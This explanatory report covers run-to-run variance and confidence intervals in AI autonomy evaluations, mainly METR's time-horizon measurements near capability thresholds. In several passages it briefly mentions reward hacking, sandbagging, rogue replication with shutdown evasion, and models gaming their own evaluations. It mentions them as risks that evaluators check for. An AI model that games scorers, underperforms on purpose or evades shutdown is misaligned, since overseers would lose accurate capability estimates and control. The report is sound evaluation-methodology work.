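# Run-to-run variance and wide error bars in measurements of AI autonomy near capability thresholds

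## What an autonomy test measures and how it can be wrong

An autonomy evaluation measures how much an AI agent can do without human help. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files and read the results, so it can pursue a goal over many steps. AI developers run these evaluations on their own models, and outside groups also run them, most prominently the research non-profit METR. The results matter because developers' safety policies, and some laws, set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add stronger safeguards, such as tighter security or limits on the model's use.

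Evaluators of AI autonomy are concerned with two abilities. One is an AI system's ability to survive and spread without people by acquiring resources, copying itself and coping with unfamiliar obstacles. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) called this "autonomous replication and adaptation". METR now tends to call it "rogue replication" and includes the ability to evade shutdown. The other is the ability to automate AI research. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, set the danger level at AI systems that speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, compared with researchers who have no AI help. Testing either ability directly would be slow, and for replication possibly unsafe, so evaluators mostly measure performance on software tasks and draw conclusions about both abilities from the results.

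### One test from start to finish

A task in METR's tests has written instructions, a field for the answer and a scorer, which is code that judges success or failure. A task suite is the set of tasks on which evaluators test an agent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed a METR suite of 228 tasks in 79 task families, which are groups of similar tasks whose results tend to be correlated. The METR researcher David Rein gave some examples of tasks in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. The easiest take a person seconds, such as picking out which of several files probably holds a password. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes minutes. One of the hardest is to repair a neural network whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) are in scrambled order, which machine-learning engineers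 need about eight hours to do decently well.

In the scrambled network task, the evaluator places a model in a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and gives it the instructions. The agent inspects the files, guesses how the network was scrambled, writes code, trains the network a little, checks the result and tries again. Rein said in 2025 that agents took about ten to fifty actions on the longer tasks, with a lot of reasoning before each. The attempt ends when the agent submits an answer or uses up its budget of tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. The scorer then returns a pass or a fail. One run is the whole attempt, from start to score.

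A single run gives little evidence of a model's ability, so METR runs each task several times. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates as it measures new models, describes the procedure. Staff first try the model on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then launch six independent runs on every task in a larger test set, about a thousand runs in all. Afterwards they check for reward hacking, in which the agent passes a task by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the work. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people review them. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

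An agent's success rate on a task is the share of its runs that pass, and the average over tasks is its success rate for the suite. That average depends heavily on how many easy tasks the suite contains, so METR converts the results into a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which it predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not to how long the agent can work. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

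An agent's true success rate can differ between tasks that take people about equally long, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent has an even chance of passing every two-hour task. METR tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on roughly a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The mixed results reflect within-task variance, the variation between repeated runs on the same task. The split between tasks it always passes and tasks it always fails is between-task variance, the variation in its true success rate from one task to another.

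METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The method used to calculate such an interval would produce a range containing the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Counting reward hacking as success would have raised the estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR then projected the trend in OpenAI's models six months ahead and took a value near the top of the projected range, 13 hours 25 minutes. It judged that even 20 hours would fall short of what either dangerous ability requires, and so concluded that the risk was low.

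Such a conclusion can be wrong in two ways. A false negative places an agent below the threshold when it is above, and a false positive does the reverse. A possible false negative appears in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR agreed with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

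### What each mistake may cost

Much of the worry about noisy results rests on the assumption that the harm from a false negative compounds for as long as it goes undetected. If a model can already do most of the work of AI research and nobody has noticed, each improvement it makes helps produce the next, while the developer keeps using security and oversight meant for a weaker system. Rein's concern is that the tests could then stop working, because a system that understands how people evaluate it may be able to game the evaluation. Replication raises a similar problem, since an agent that gains resources can spend them on more copies. After a false positive, the developer pays for security it did not need, delays a release and perhaps loses some customers, but on this view these losses stay about the same from month to month and end when a better test clears the model.

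Some people dispute this. Rein himself pointed out that a shortage of computing power or data could hold back AI progress even if the supply of research labour grew by several orders of magnitude. Nguyen and Fithian describe researchers as wildly divided, with some expecting an abrupt transformation and others treating AI as a normal technology. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the assessment as finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further speed-up over the next year. This is good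 evidence of some feedback, but it doesn't establish that the feedback will keep strengthening. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The claim about false alarms is also questionable. A developer that holds back while its competitors continue may fall further behind each month, and repeated false alarms could make people slower to act on a true one.

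### Four sources of error

Error can enter through chance within a run, the choice of tasks, the statistical model, and the gap between test tasks and real work.

Chance enters within a run because language models normally choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same agent on the same task soon diverge. One may find the right repair for the scrambled network early, while the other may use its whole budget on a bad guess. More runs average this out, but they take more computing time and some extra review.

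More runs give a more exact success rate on the tasks already in the suite, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. A different sample of equally reasonable tasks could have given a different answer. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) called this the most important source of uncertainty in its results and said it was often a factor of two in both directions. The suite then had about 230 tasks to cover work that takes humans anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours, and the tasks also differed in topic and messiness. Removing only seven tasks, which METR had found to be faulty, raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

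The statistical model is the set of assumptions that turns passes and fails into a time horizon. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. The statistical model also treats the human time for each task as exact, but METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks in the suite that Nguyen and Fithian studied and used an expert's figure instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and got confidence intervals 14% wider. METR thinks reasonable changes to the analysis mostly leave the estimates inside the published intervals, but this is only moderately reassuring because those intervals are wide.

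An autonomy test can also be wrong because its tasks differ from real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and code can score them. Most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge of earlier work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it scored the work as a whole instead of by algorithm. Results also vary by subject matter. In a note on the limits of its method, METR reported time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks.

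METR has since tried to narrow the gap. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes work that calls for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports two of the results: models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

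This gap is systematic, so error bars don't capture it. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts from its own data and recording how much the estimate varies. If every task in the suite is tidier than real work, every resample will be too. Adding thousands more tasks of the same kind would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still be wrong about real work.

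So far, tests seem mostly to have overstated what agents can do. METR noted in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that earlier agents could solve many hour-long coding challenges while making catastrophic errors at stocking a vending machine, so it treats test results as a rough upper bound on real-world ability. Future systems may not follow this pattern. Tests can also understate what a model can do. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues expected that further training of the models they tested could produce substantially more competent agents, even if nobody aimed that training at replication.

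### Ruling in and ruling out

Showing that an agent has an ability is easier than showing that it lacks one. If an agent repairs the scrambled network and reviewers find no cheating, it can do that task at least some of the time, because a success that takes dozens of correct steps is unlikely to be luck. That success doesn't establish how reliably the agent can do the task, or whether the task represents the dangerous ability.

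Failure has many more possible explanations than success. The task may be broken, the scaffold may suit the model badly, the token budget may be too small, or the agent may be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. There may also be another route to the same dangerous result that nobody thought to test. METR considered such possibilities for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It tried two other scaffolds, which seemed to do worse, and found that using more than five million tokens per attempt helped only modestly. It found no evidence of sandbagging in the model's written reasoning, but described its evidence as weak. It also relied on statements from OpenAI that it did not independently verify, including that the company had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. A claim that a model lacks an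 ability depends on such checks and statements being correct.

Noise makes the imbalance worse. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the threshold were one hour, the whole interval would lie above it, and the evaluator could say with some confidence that the model had crossed it. With a threshold of 16 hours, the evaluator could not rule the ability out, because the interval extends past 16 hours even though the best estimate is less than a third of that.

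The upper end is also harder to estimate, because it depends on the agent failing at long tasks. A suite may have too few long tasks to put an upper bound on the strongest agents, a condition known as saturation. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it was then using.

Hard tasks alone would not solve the problem, because developers also want assurance about models they have not yet built. In 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues tested agents that completed only the easiest of 12 tasks, but still said that their tests could not rule out replication by near-future agents. Developers have tried other kinds of evidence, including surveys of their own staff. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of model use had too small a sample and questions too coarse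 to show much about the overall level of risk.

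## How few tasks and few runs produce wide intervals

The width of a confidence interval depends mostly on the number of tasks in the suite, and less on the number of runs per task. Much later work builds on the approach in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a huge, unseen pool of similar questions. The evaluator wants to estimate the agent's average success rate over the whole pool from that one sample.

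### Why tasks and runs count differently

If an agent's true success rate on a task is p, a single run scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the score has variance p(1 − p). This variance is largest, at 0.25, when the agent has an even chance of passing, and zero when it always passes or always fails. Averaging m independent runs per task divides the variance by m, and averaging over N tasks divides it by N again. Run-to-run chance therefore adds W/(N × m) to the variance of the suite's mean score, where W is the average of p(1 − p) over the task pool.

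Now suppose the evaluator ran the agent so many times that it knew p exactly for every task in the suite. The mean score would still depend on which N tasks the suite happened to contain. If B is the variance of p across the pool, or the between-task variance, the average of N randomly drawn values of p has variance B/N. Luck within runs averages out to zero whichever tasks are in the suite, so the two parts are uncorrelated and simply add:

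variance of the mean score = B/N + W/(N × m)

The number of tasks divides both terms of the variance, while the number of runs divides only one. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score if the errors roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve.

For example, an agent might always succeed on a third of the tasks in a pool, never succeed on another third, and succeed half the time on the rest, which is roughly the pattern METR found for its GPT-5 agent on tasks of about two hours. Its true average is 50%. Two-thirds of the tasks have success rates 0.5 away from that average and the rest lie exactly on it, so B is 2/3 × 0.5² = 1/6. Only the half-and-half tasks have any within-task variance, 0.25 each, so W is 1/3 × 0.25 = 1/12. With 20 tasks and one run each, the variance is (1/6 + 1/12)/20 = 0.0125,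 the standard error is 11 percentage points, and the interval is about ±22 points. A score of 50% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 72%.

The same arithmetic gives the widths for other designs. The last column is for an evaluator who cares only about the tasks in the suite, so it omits the B/N term.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | 95% interval for the pool | 95% interval for these tasks only |
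|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | ±22 points | ±13 points |
| 20 | 6 | 120 | ±19 points | ±5 points |
| 20 | unlimited | unlimited | ±18 points | ±0 points |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | ±15.5 points | ±9 points |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | ±9 points | ±5 points |

Going from one run to six narrows the interval for the pool by only three points, and an infinite number of further runs would narrow it by less than one more point. Forty tasks with one run each give a narrower interval than 20 tasks with any number of runs. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* that an evaluator with a fixed total number of runs should use as many different tasks as possible and repeat them only when the tasks run out, because W/(N × m) stays the same however the runs are divided. That assumes new tasks are available, and writing a long one costs far more than launching another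 run.

Small suites are still in use. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) has 24 tasks and runs each one once in each of its main test conditions, so each task accounts for about 4.2 percentage points of the score. For a score near 50%, the formula gives an interval of about ±20 points, or nearly five tasks either way.

### How much repetition can help

The balance between B and W varies from suite to suite. The intraclass correlation, B/(B + W), is the share of variance in single-run scores that comes from real differences between tasks. In the example it is 1/6 divided by 1/4, or 0.67. The other third comes from chance differences between runs of the same task, so repeating runs can reduce the variance of the mean score by at most a third.

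Miller worked through a case where repetition helps more. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6, so the intraclass correlation is only a third. Most of the benefit again comes from the first few runs. Two runs per task cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Mustahsan and colleagues ran two agents 64 times on each question they used from GAIA, a test of general assistants that need tools such as web search. The intraclass correlation, which here is the share of variance due to differences between questions, ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest value came from an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model on the hardest questions, where it was right 6.6% of the time. About 70% of the variance there came from differences between runs of the same question, so repeated runs would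 narrow the interval a good deal.

Mustahsan and colleagues describe an intraclass correlation below 0.5 as poor reliability. That is a fair description of how well one run measures one task, but the correlation is a poor guide to the precision of the suite's average. With one run per task and a true average of 50%, B and W always sum to 0.25, so 20 tasks give ±22 points whatever the intraclass correlation is. A low value can also mean that the tasks are all about equally hard. Some studies use the statistic to compare things other than tasks. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), it measures how well one run distinguishes one configuration of an agent from another.

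### When only the suite matters

The intervals in the table's second column are much narrower, and sometimes they are the right ones to use. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the success rate on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", the rate across all similar questions. The two need different intervals, and a pair of models can differ significantly on the first measure without differing significantly on the second. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives examples where only the specific questions matter, including a driving test with published questions and a famous unsolved problem. The same could be true for a safety team if one of its tasks were itself the dangerous act. But autonomy tasks usually represent a much wider range of work, so an interval for the suite alone would understate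 the uncertainty.

Studies of how small a suite can be have a similar problem. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replays completed test records in different orders to see when a subset of tasks leads to the same decision as the full suite. This can save money on an existing suite, but the paper states that the method doesn't estimate performance on future tasks.

More runs help a lot in the common case where an evaluator compares two models on the same tasks, even if the evaluator cares about the pool. The models tend to find the same tasks hard, so much of the between-task variance cancels out of the difference between their scores. Wang measured this for many pairs of models and found that run-to-run variation was usually the larger remaining source of error. For two training runs that began from the same model, the error from the choice of tasks was about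 a sixth of the error from run-to-run variation. An evaluator could use such a comparison to check whether a new model is more capable than one it has already cleared. But between-task variance doesn't cancel when the evaluator compares a score with a capability threshold, because the threshold is a fixed value.

The opposite mistake is to treat every run as a new task. Mustahsan and colleagues do this in one of their formulas, which divides by the total number of runs, although they warn against pooling elsewhere. For 20 tasks with six runs each, the formula would give ±9 points, the precision of a suite with 120 different tasks, instead of ±19. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) demonstrates the error in a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The correct standard error was 7.3 points and the pooled one was 2.5, about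 2.9 times too small. Adding runs kept shrinking the pooled figure, while the correct one still reflected the uncertainty from having only 20 tasks.

All of this assumes that tasks are drawn at random from a pool, but in practice people write tasks and choose which to keep. If they deliberately spread the tasks across levels of difficulty, a second suite built the same way would resemble the first more closely than a random draw would, and the formula would overstate the error. The formula also leaves out any bias in the mix of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts cannot correct this bias.

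### Tasks that come in families

The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, but tasks in the same family are not. Five of them might require the agent to repair slightly different neural networks. The agent will probably pass most of them or fail most of them, depending on whether it knows the technique, so the evaluator learns less than it would from five unrelated tasks.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. The ordinary calculation uses each score's distance from the average. The clustered version also multiplies the deviations of every pair of tasks in the same family and adds these products to the variance. When tasks in a family tend to score above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the interval widens. If the tasks in each family always succeed or fail together, each family counts as one task. If their results are unrelated, the correction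 is close to zero.

If every family has g tasks and scores in the same family have a correlation of r, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (g − 1)r. If the 20 tasks in the earlier example came from five families of four, with a correlation of 0.5, the variance would be 2.5 times as large. The interval with one run per task would then be about ±35 points instead of ±22. A developer who ignored the families would report the narrower interval and be much too confident in the result.

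Miller found this effect in tests of Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. It was nearly twice the ordinary one on a mathematics test that repeats 250 problems in several languages, but only 1.1 times on another reading test. The size of the correction is therefore hard to guess in advance. For an average over the whole suite, METR's 228 tasks in 79 families could give as much information as anywhere from about 79 to 228 independent tasks.

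Families may not be the only clusters. Tasks can also share an author, a software environment or a subject, and Milletarì and Kundu show that the same decomposition applies at each higher level. Their data came from about 500 tasks in five business scenarios, so anyone generalising to new kinds of business would have only five independent examples, however many tasks each contained.

### Where the normal curve fails

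The variance formula holds for a suite of any size, but multiplying the standard error by 1.96 to get an interval requires a large suite. This method relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent scores approximately follow a normal curve. Miller recommended the method for tests with many questions. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred questions.

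They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, where they knew the true success rate, and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. The normal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which use the same kind of resampling as METR's time horizons, were also too narrow, though METR's suite is larger than these tests. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items, based on separate simulations. The paper's software reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items.

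The normal method fails worst near 0% and 100%. If an agent passes 19 of 20 tasks, the method gives an interval from 85% to 105%, and if the agent passes all 20, the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which contains every true success rate under which the observed score would not be surprising. For 19 out of 20, it runs from 76% to 99%. The choice matters less near 50%. For 10 out of 20, the Wilson interval is about ±20 points and the normal one ±22.

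The Wilson interval assumes independent tasks, so it doesn't account for families of related tasks. Clustered standard errors only partly account for them in small suites. In the simulations with clusters, only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every size. A Bayesian method starts with an assumed range of plausible success rates and updates it with the results. The comparison somewhat favoured this method, because the main simulations generated data from the same assumptions it used. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the assumptions, it generally still did at least as well as the normal method. It seems the best available choice for a suite with a few dozen tasks in a handful of families, but no method can make up for having so few families.

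### What zero successes can rule out

Safety claims often rest on scores at or near zero. For example, a developer may report that its model failed all of the hardest tasks and conclude that the model lacks the ability they test.

Suppose an agent attempts n independent tasks once each and fails them all. If its true success rate on such tasks is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 5 tasks the bound is 45%, and for 10 tasks it is 26%. An agent with a true success rate of 25% would still fail all 10 tasks more than 5% of the time. It takes 59 tasks to bring the bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

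Medical researchers have long used a shortcut to bound the risk of a harm that never occurred in a study. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a 2007 guide for reviewers of medical trials, recommends an upper bound of 3/n when the sample size n is larger than 30. It also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the original researchers looked for harm. For an autonomy test, the equivalent question is how hard the evaluator tried to get the model to succeed.

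Running the same tasks more times doesn't lower the bound. If the agent fails five tasks six times each, putting n = 30 into the formula would give a bound of 9.5%, which is too low because the agent might always pass 45% of the tasks in the pool and never pass the others. There would then be a 5% chance that all five tasks in the suite were ones it can't do, and every run would fail however many the evaluator did. If the five tasks came from only two families, and tasks in a family succeed or fail together, the bound would rise to 78%. Even for a single task, six failures out of six are compatible with a success rate of up to 39%.

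This matters because an ability may be dangerous even if it is unreliable. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that must pass several milestones in order, such as the steps of setting up its own infrastructure. In one case, an evaluator tests four milestones separately, ten times each, and the agent fails every test. An agent with an 8.8% chance of success at each milestone would still fail all 40 tests 2.5% of the time. The evaluator then needs to work out how many attempts such an agent could make before it had more than a 1% chance of completing the whole chain.

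The answer depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and the same record supports a completion risk below 1% for at least 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the record supports that bound for only 10 attempts. Both figures also assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the test, which we can't check from the test alone.

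A record with no successes is still informative. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that its value depends on which possibilities the evaluator wants to tell apart. Suppose an agent fails all ten long tasks it attempts. That result is about 600 times more likely if the agent's true success rate is 5% than if it is 50%, which is nearly conclusive. But it is only 1.7 times more likely at 5% than at 10%, so it barely helps to distinguish those two rates. Ten failures on hard tasks can therefore support a claim that an agent is not good at this kind of work, but not that it is unable to do it.

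### The chance of noticing a real difference

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference is real. An evaluator can calculate it in advance to find out whether the test is worth running.

Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate and the agent's true rate is 70%. The evaluator runs the agent once on each of 20 independent tasks, and will declare it above the threshold only if an agent with a true rate of exactly 50% would have at most a 5% chance of scoring as high. That requires at least 15 passes, which the agent would get only 42% of the time. With 40 tasks, it would need 26 passes and would get at least that many about 81% of the time.

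Miller calculated that detecting a three-point difference between two models 80% of the time would take about 970 independent questions, even if both models answered the same questions and their scores on each question did not vary between runs. No suite of long autonomy tasks mentioned so far is close to that size.

Low power makes false negatives more likely. If a developer fails to show that its model has crossed a threshold, this is weak evidence that the model is below it, unless the test would probably have detected a model above it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that single-run scores on a 500-task coding suite could differ by 2.2 to 6 points, and recommends using power calculations to choose the number of runs. This makes sense for comparing agents on a fixed suite, but the power of the 20-task test would stay at 42% with more runs if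 the agent got the same result on each task every time.

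## What happens when the same agent is run many times

Within-task variance can be anywhere from 0 to 0.25, so evaluators have to repeat runs to measure it. In the largest experiment of this kind, Bjarnason and colleagues recorded 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Each of its 500 tasks asks an agent to fix a reported problem in a real software project, and automated tests check the fix.

### Ten repeats of a 500-task suite

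The experiment used three models whose parameters anyone can download. Qwen3-32B is a mid-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is the same model with extra training in coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model. Each was run in two scaffolds, a minimal one called nano-agent and a fuller one called R2E-Gym, and at two settings of temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. Each of the 12 resulting configurations made ten sweeps of the suite, where a sweep is one run on each of the 500 tasks.

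The gap between a configuration's best and worst sweeps, out of ten, ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent averaged 31.4% at its usual temperature, with individual sweeps scoring from 28.8% to 32.4%. This gap tends to grow with more sweeps, so the standard deviation is a better measure. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across configurations, with a median of 1.5.

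These figures are small because averaging over 500 tasks removes most of the random variation. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks implies an average within-task variance of about 0.11 (500 × 0.015²). Two runs of the same task would then end differently about 22% of the time, since the chance of disagreement is twice the within-task variance. With the same variance and only 20 tasks, the standard deviation of the overall score would be 7.5 points. Autonomy suites have few long tasks, so they are closer to the 20-task case.

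### How many repeats a comparison needs

Even with 500 tasks, a difference due to chance can easily be mistaken for progress. If two equally good agents each run through the tasks once, and the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, their scores will differ by two points or more about a third of the time.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many sweeps each agent needs to detect a real difference. For a true difference Δ and a standard deviation σ, the number is 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)². The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

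| True difference | Sweeps per agent, σ = 0.7 points | Sweeps per agent, σ = 1.5 points | Sweeps per agent, σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the median standard deviation, detecting a two-point gain takes 9 sweeps per agent, or 9,000 runs for the pair. A one-point gain takes 36 sweeps each, or 36,000 runs. The smallest entries in the table are valid only if the evaluator already knows σ, which nobody can estimate from a single sweep. The formula also requires sweep scores to follow a normal curve. Eleven of the 12 configurations passed a normality test, though the test is weak with only ten scores.

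Few threshold decisions depend on a difference of one or two points on a 500-task benchmark, so the table is mainly useful for comparing a new model with one the developer has already cleared.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't make runs identical

Setting the temperature to 0 did not lower the standard deviation for any of the six pairs of model and scaffold, even though a model at temperature 0 always picks the most probable token and so in theory should produce the same result on every repeat. For Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points, but that rise could be chance, because ten sweeps give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

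This variation comes mostly from how computers do arithmetic. They round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware, on how the system divides the work between processors, and on how many other requests it handles in the same batch. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) gives similar reasons for variation in commercial services, including load balancing, which spreads requests over many machines. Bjarnason and colleagues saw the variation both on their own machines and on those of Mistral, which makes Devstral-2.

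Setting the temperature to 0 can also make an agent worse. DeepSWE-preview's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2's hardly changed. An evaluator who chose temperature 0 to get repeatable results could therefore underestimate a model's ability and still see results vary between runs. In a test for dangerous abilities, such an underestimate makes a false negative more likely.

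### How a small difference grows

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same task, token by token, and found that they typically first differed within the first 1% of the record. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference was at the fifth token at the usual temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. After that, each run continues from different text, so the model may choose a different command, which returns different information, which affects the next choice.

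One of their examples involves Django, a framework for building websites. Its Paginator class splits a long list into pages, and the task was to let programmers loop over those pages directly. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The run that wrote "search" guessed the right file path and looked only in that file, but it put the new method in the wrong place, which caused a syntax error, and the run failed. The other run searched a whole directory, read more of the code, found the right place for the method and passed.

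This shows how a trivial difference could lead to opposite results, but one example doesn't prove that the wording at token 94 decided the outcome. Nearly all pairs of runs diverge early, and most still end the same way. Some tasks have many routes to success, and others have none that the agent can find. To learn which choices matter, researchers would have to restart many runs from the same intermediate point and count how many succeed.

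### Stronger models are not always steadier

Better models are not always more consistent, so run-to-run noise may not fade as AI improves. Mustahsan and colleagues provide some of the best data on this, because they repeated each question 64 times. They used all 165 questions in the public part of GAIA, which has three levels of difficulty, and 50 from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. The table compares two OpenAI models with web search, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5. The last column is calculated from the variances the paper reports.

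| Questions | Model | Success rate | Intraclass correlation | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, easiest | GPT-4o | 23% | 0.56 | 16% |
| GAIA, easiest | GPT-5 | 62% | 0.77 | 11% |
| GAIA, hardest | GPT-4o | 7% | 0.30 | 9% |
| GAIA, hardest | GPT-5 | 44% | 0.63 | 19% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 64% | 0.74 | 13% |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77% | 0.50 | 18% |

On GAIA's hardest questions, GPT-5 had twice the intraclass correlation of GPT-4o, but two of its runs on the same question were also twice as likely to disagree. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude from the higher correlations that GPT-5 is the more consistent model on GAIA, which is misleading for these questions. GPT-4o was consistent on them mainly because it nearly always failed. GPT-5 could reliably answer some of them, which raised the between-task variance and therefore the correlation, but there were also more that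 it got right in only some runs.

They also found that an agent looks steadier than it is when it is run only a few times. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions, the estimated correlation was 0.43 with two runs per question, 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. With few runs, lucky and unlucky streaks look like real differences in difficulty between questions. The estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs on the easier questions and about 32 on the hardest. METR uses fewer, at six runs per task.

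The questions are very different from autonomy tasks. Each had a two-minute time limit, and the researchers counted timeouts as wrong answers. A language model graded the answers, and nobody formally checked whether it graded consistently. Some of the measured variation may therefore come from slow servers or inconsistent grading.

A stronger model can be very consistent from run to run on tasks well within its reach. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same outcome in all three runs on 93% of tasks, compared with 78–79% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-3.2. This implies that two runs of the same task would differ about 5% of the time for Claude and 14% for the others. But these tasks took only about four to seven model calls, so a run had few chances to go wrong.

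### When the agent has to find its own way

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* tested agents on longer tasks, in which they had to find a published scientific model and use it correctly, for instance to estimate galaxies' redshifts (a measure of distance) from images. The researchers ran each of 432 configurations five times on each of four tasks, for 8,640 runs in all. The configurations differed in the information the agent received, how it reasoned, whether it was prompted to check its work, its time limit and the size of its Qwen3.5 model.

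On average across the tasks, 42% of configurations finished in some runs but not in others. On the three tasks where the scientific model outperforms the language model alone, differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for 53.9% of the variance in scores among runs that made a genuine attempt, and 60.6% among all completed runs.

The share of variance that comes from repeats depends on which configurations the researchers compared, so the result doesn't show that half of any agent's score is luck. If they had compared only nearly identical configurations, almost all the variance would have come from repeats. The paper's advice to use about five runs per configuration also depends on which configurations they compared. Five is the average needed to tell these configurations apart, and the galaxy and RNA tasks needed about seven.

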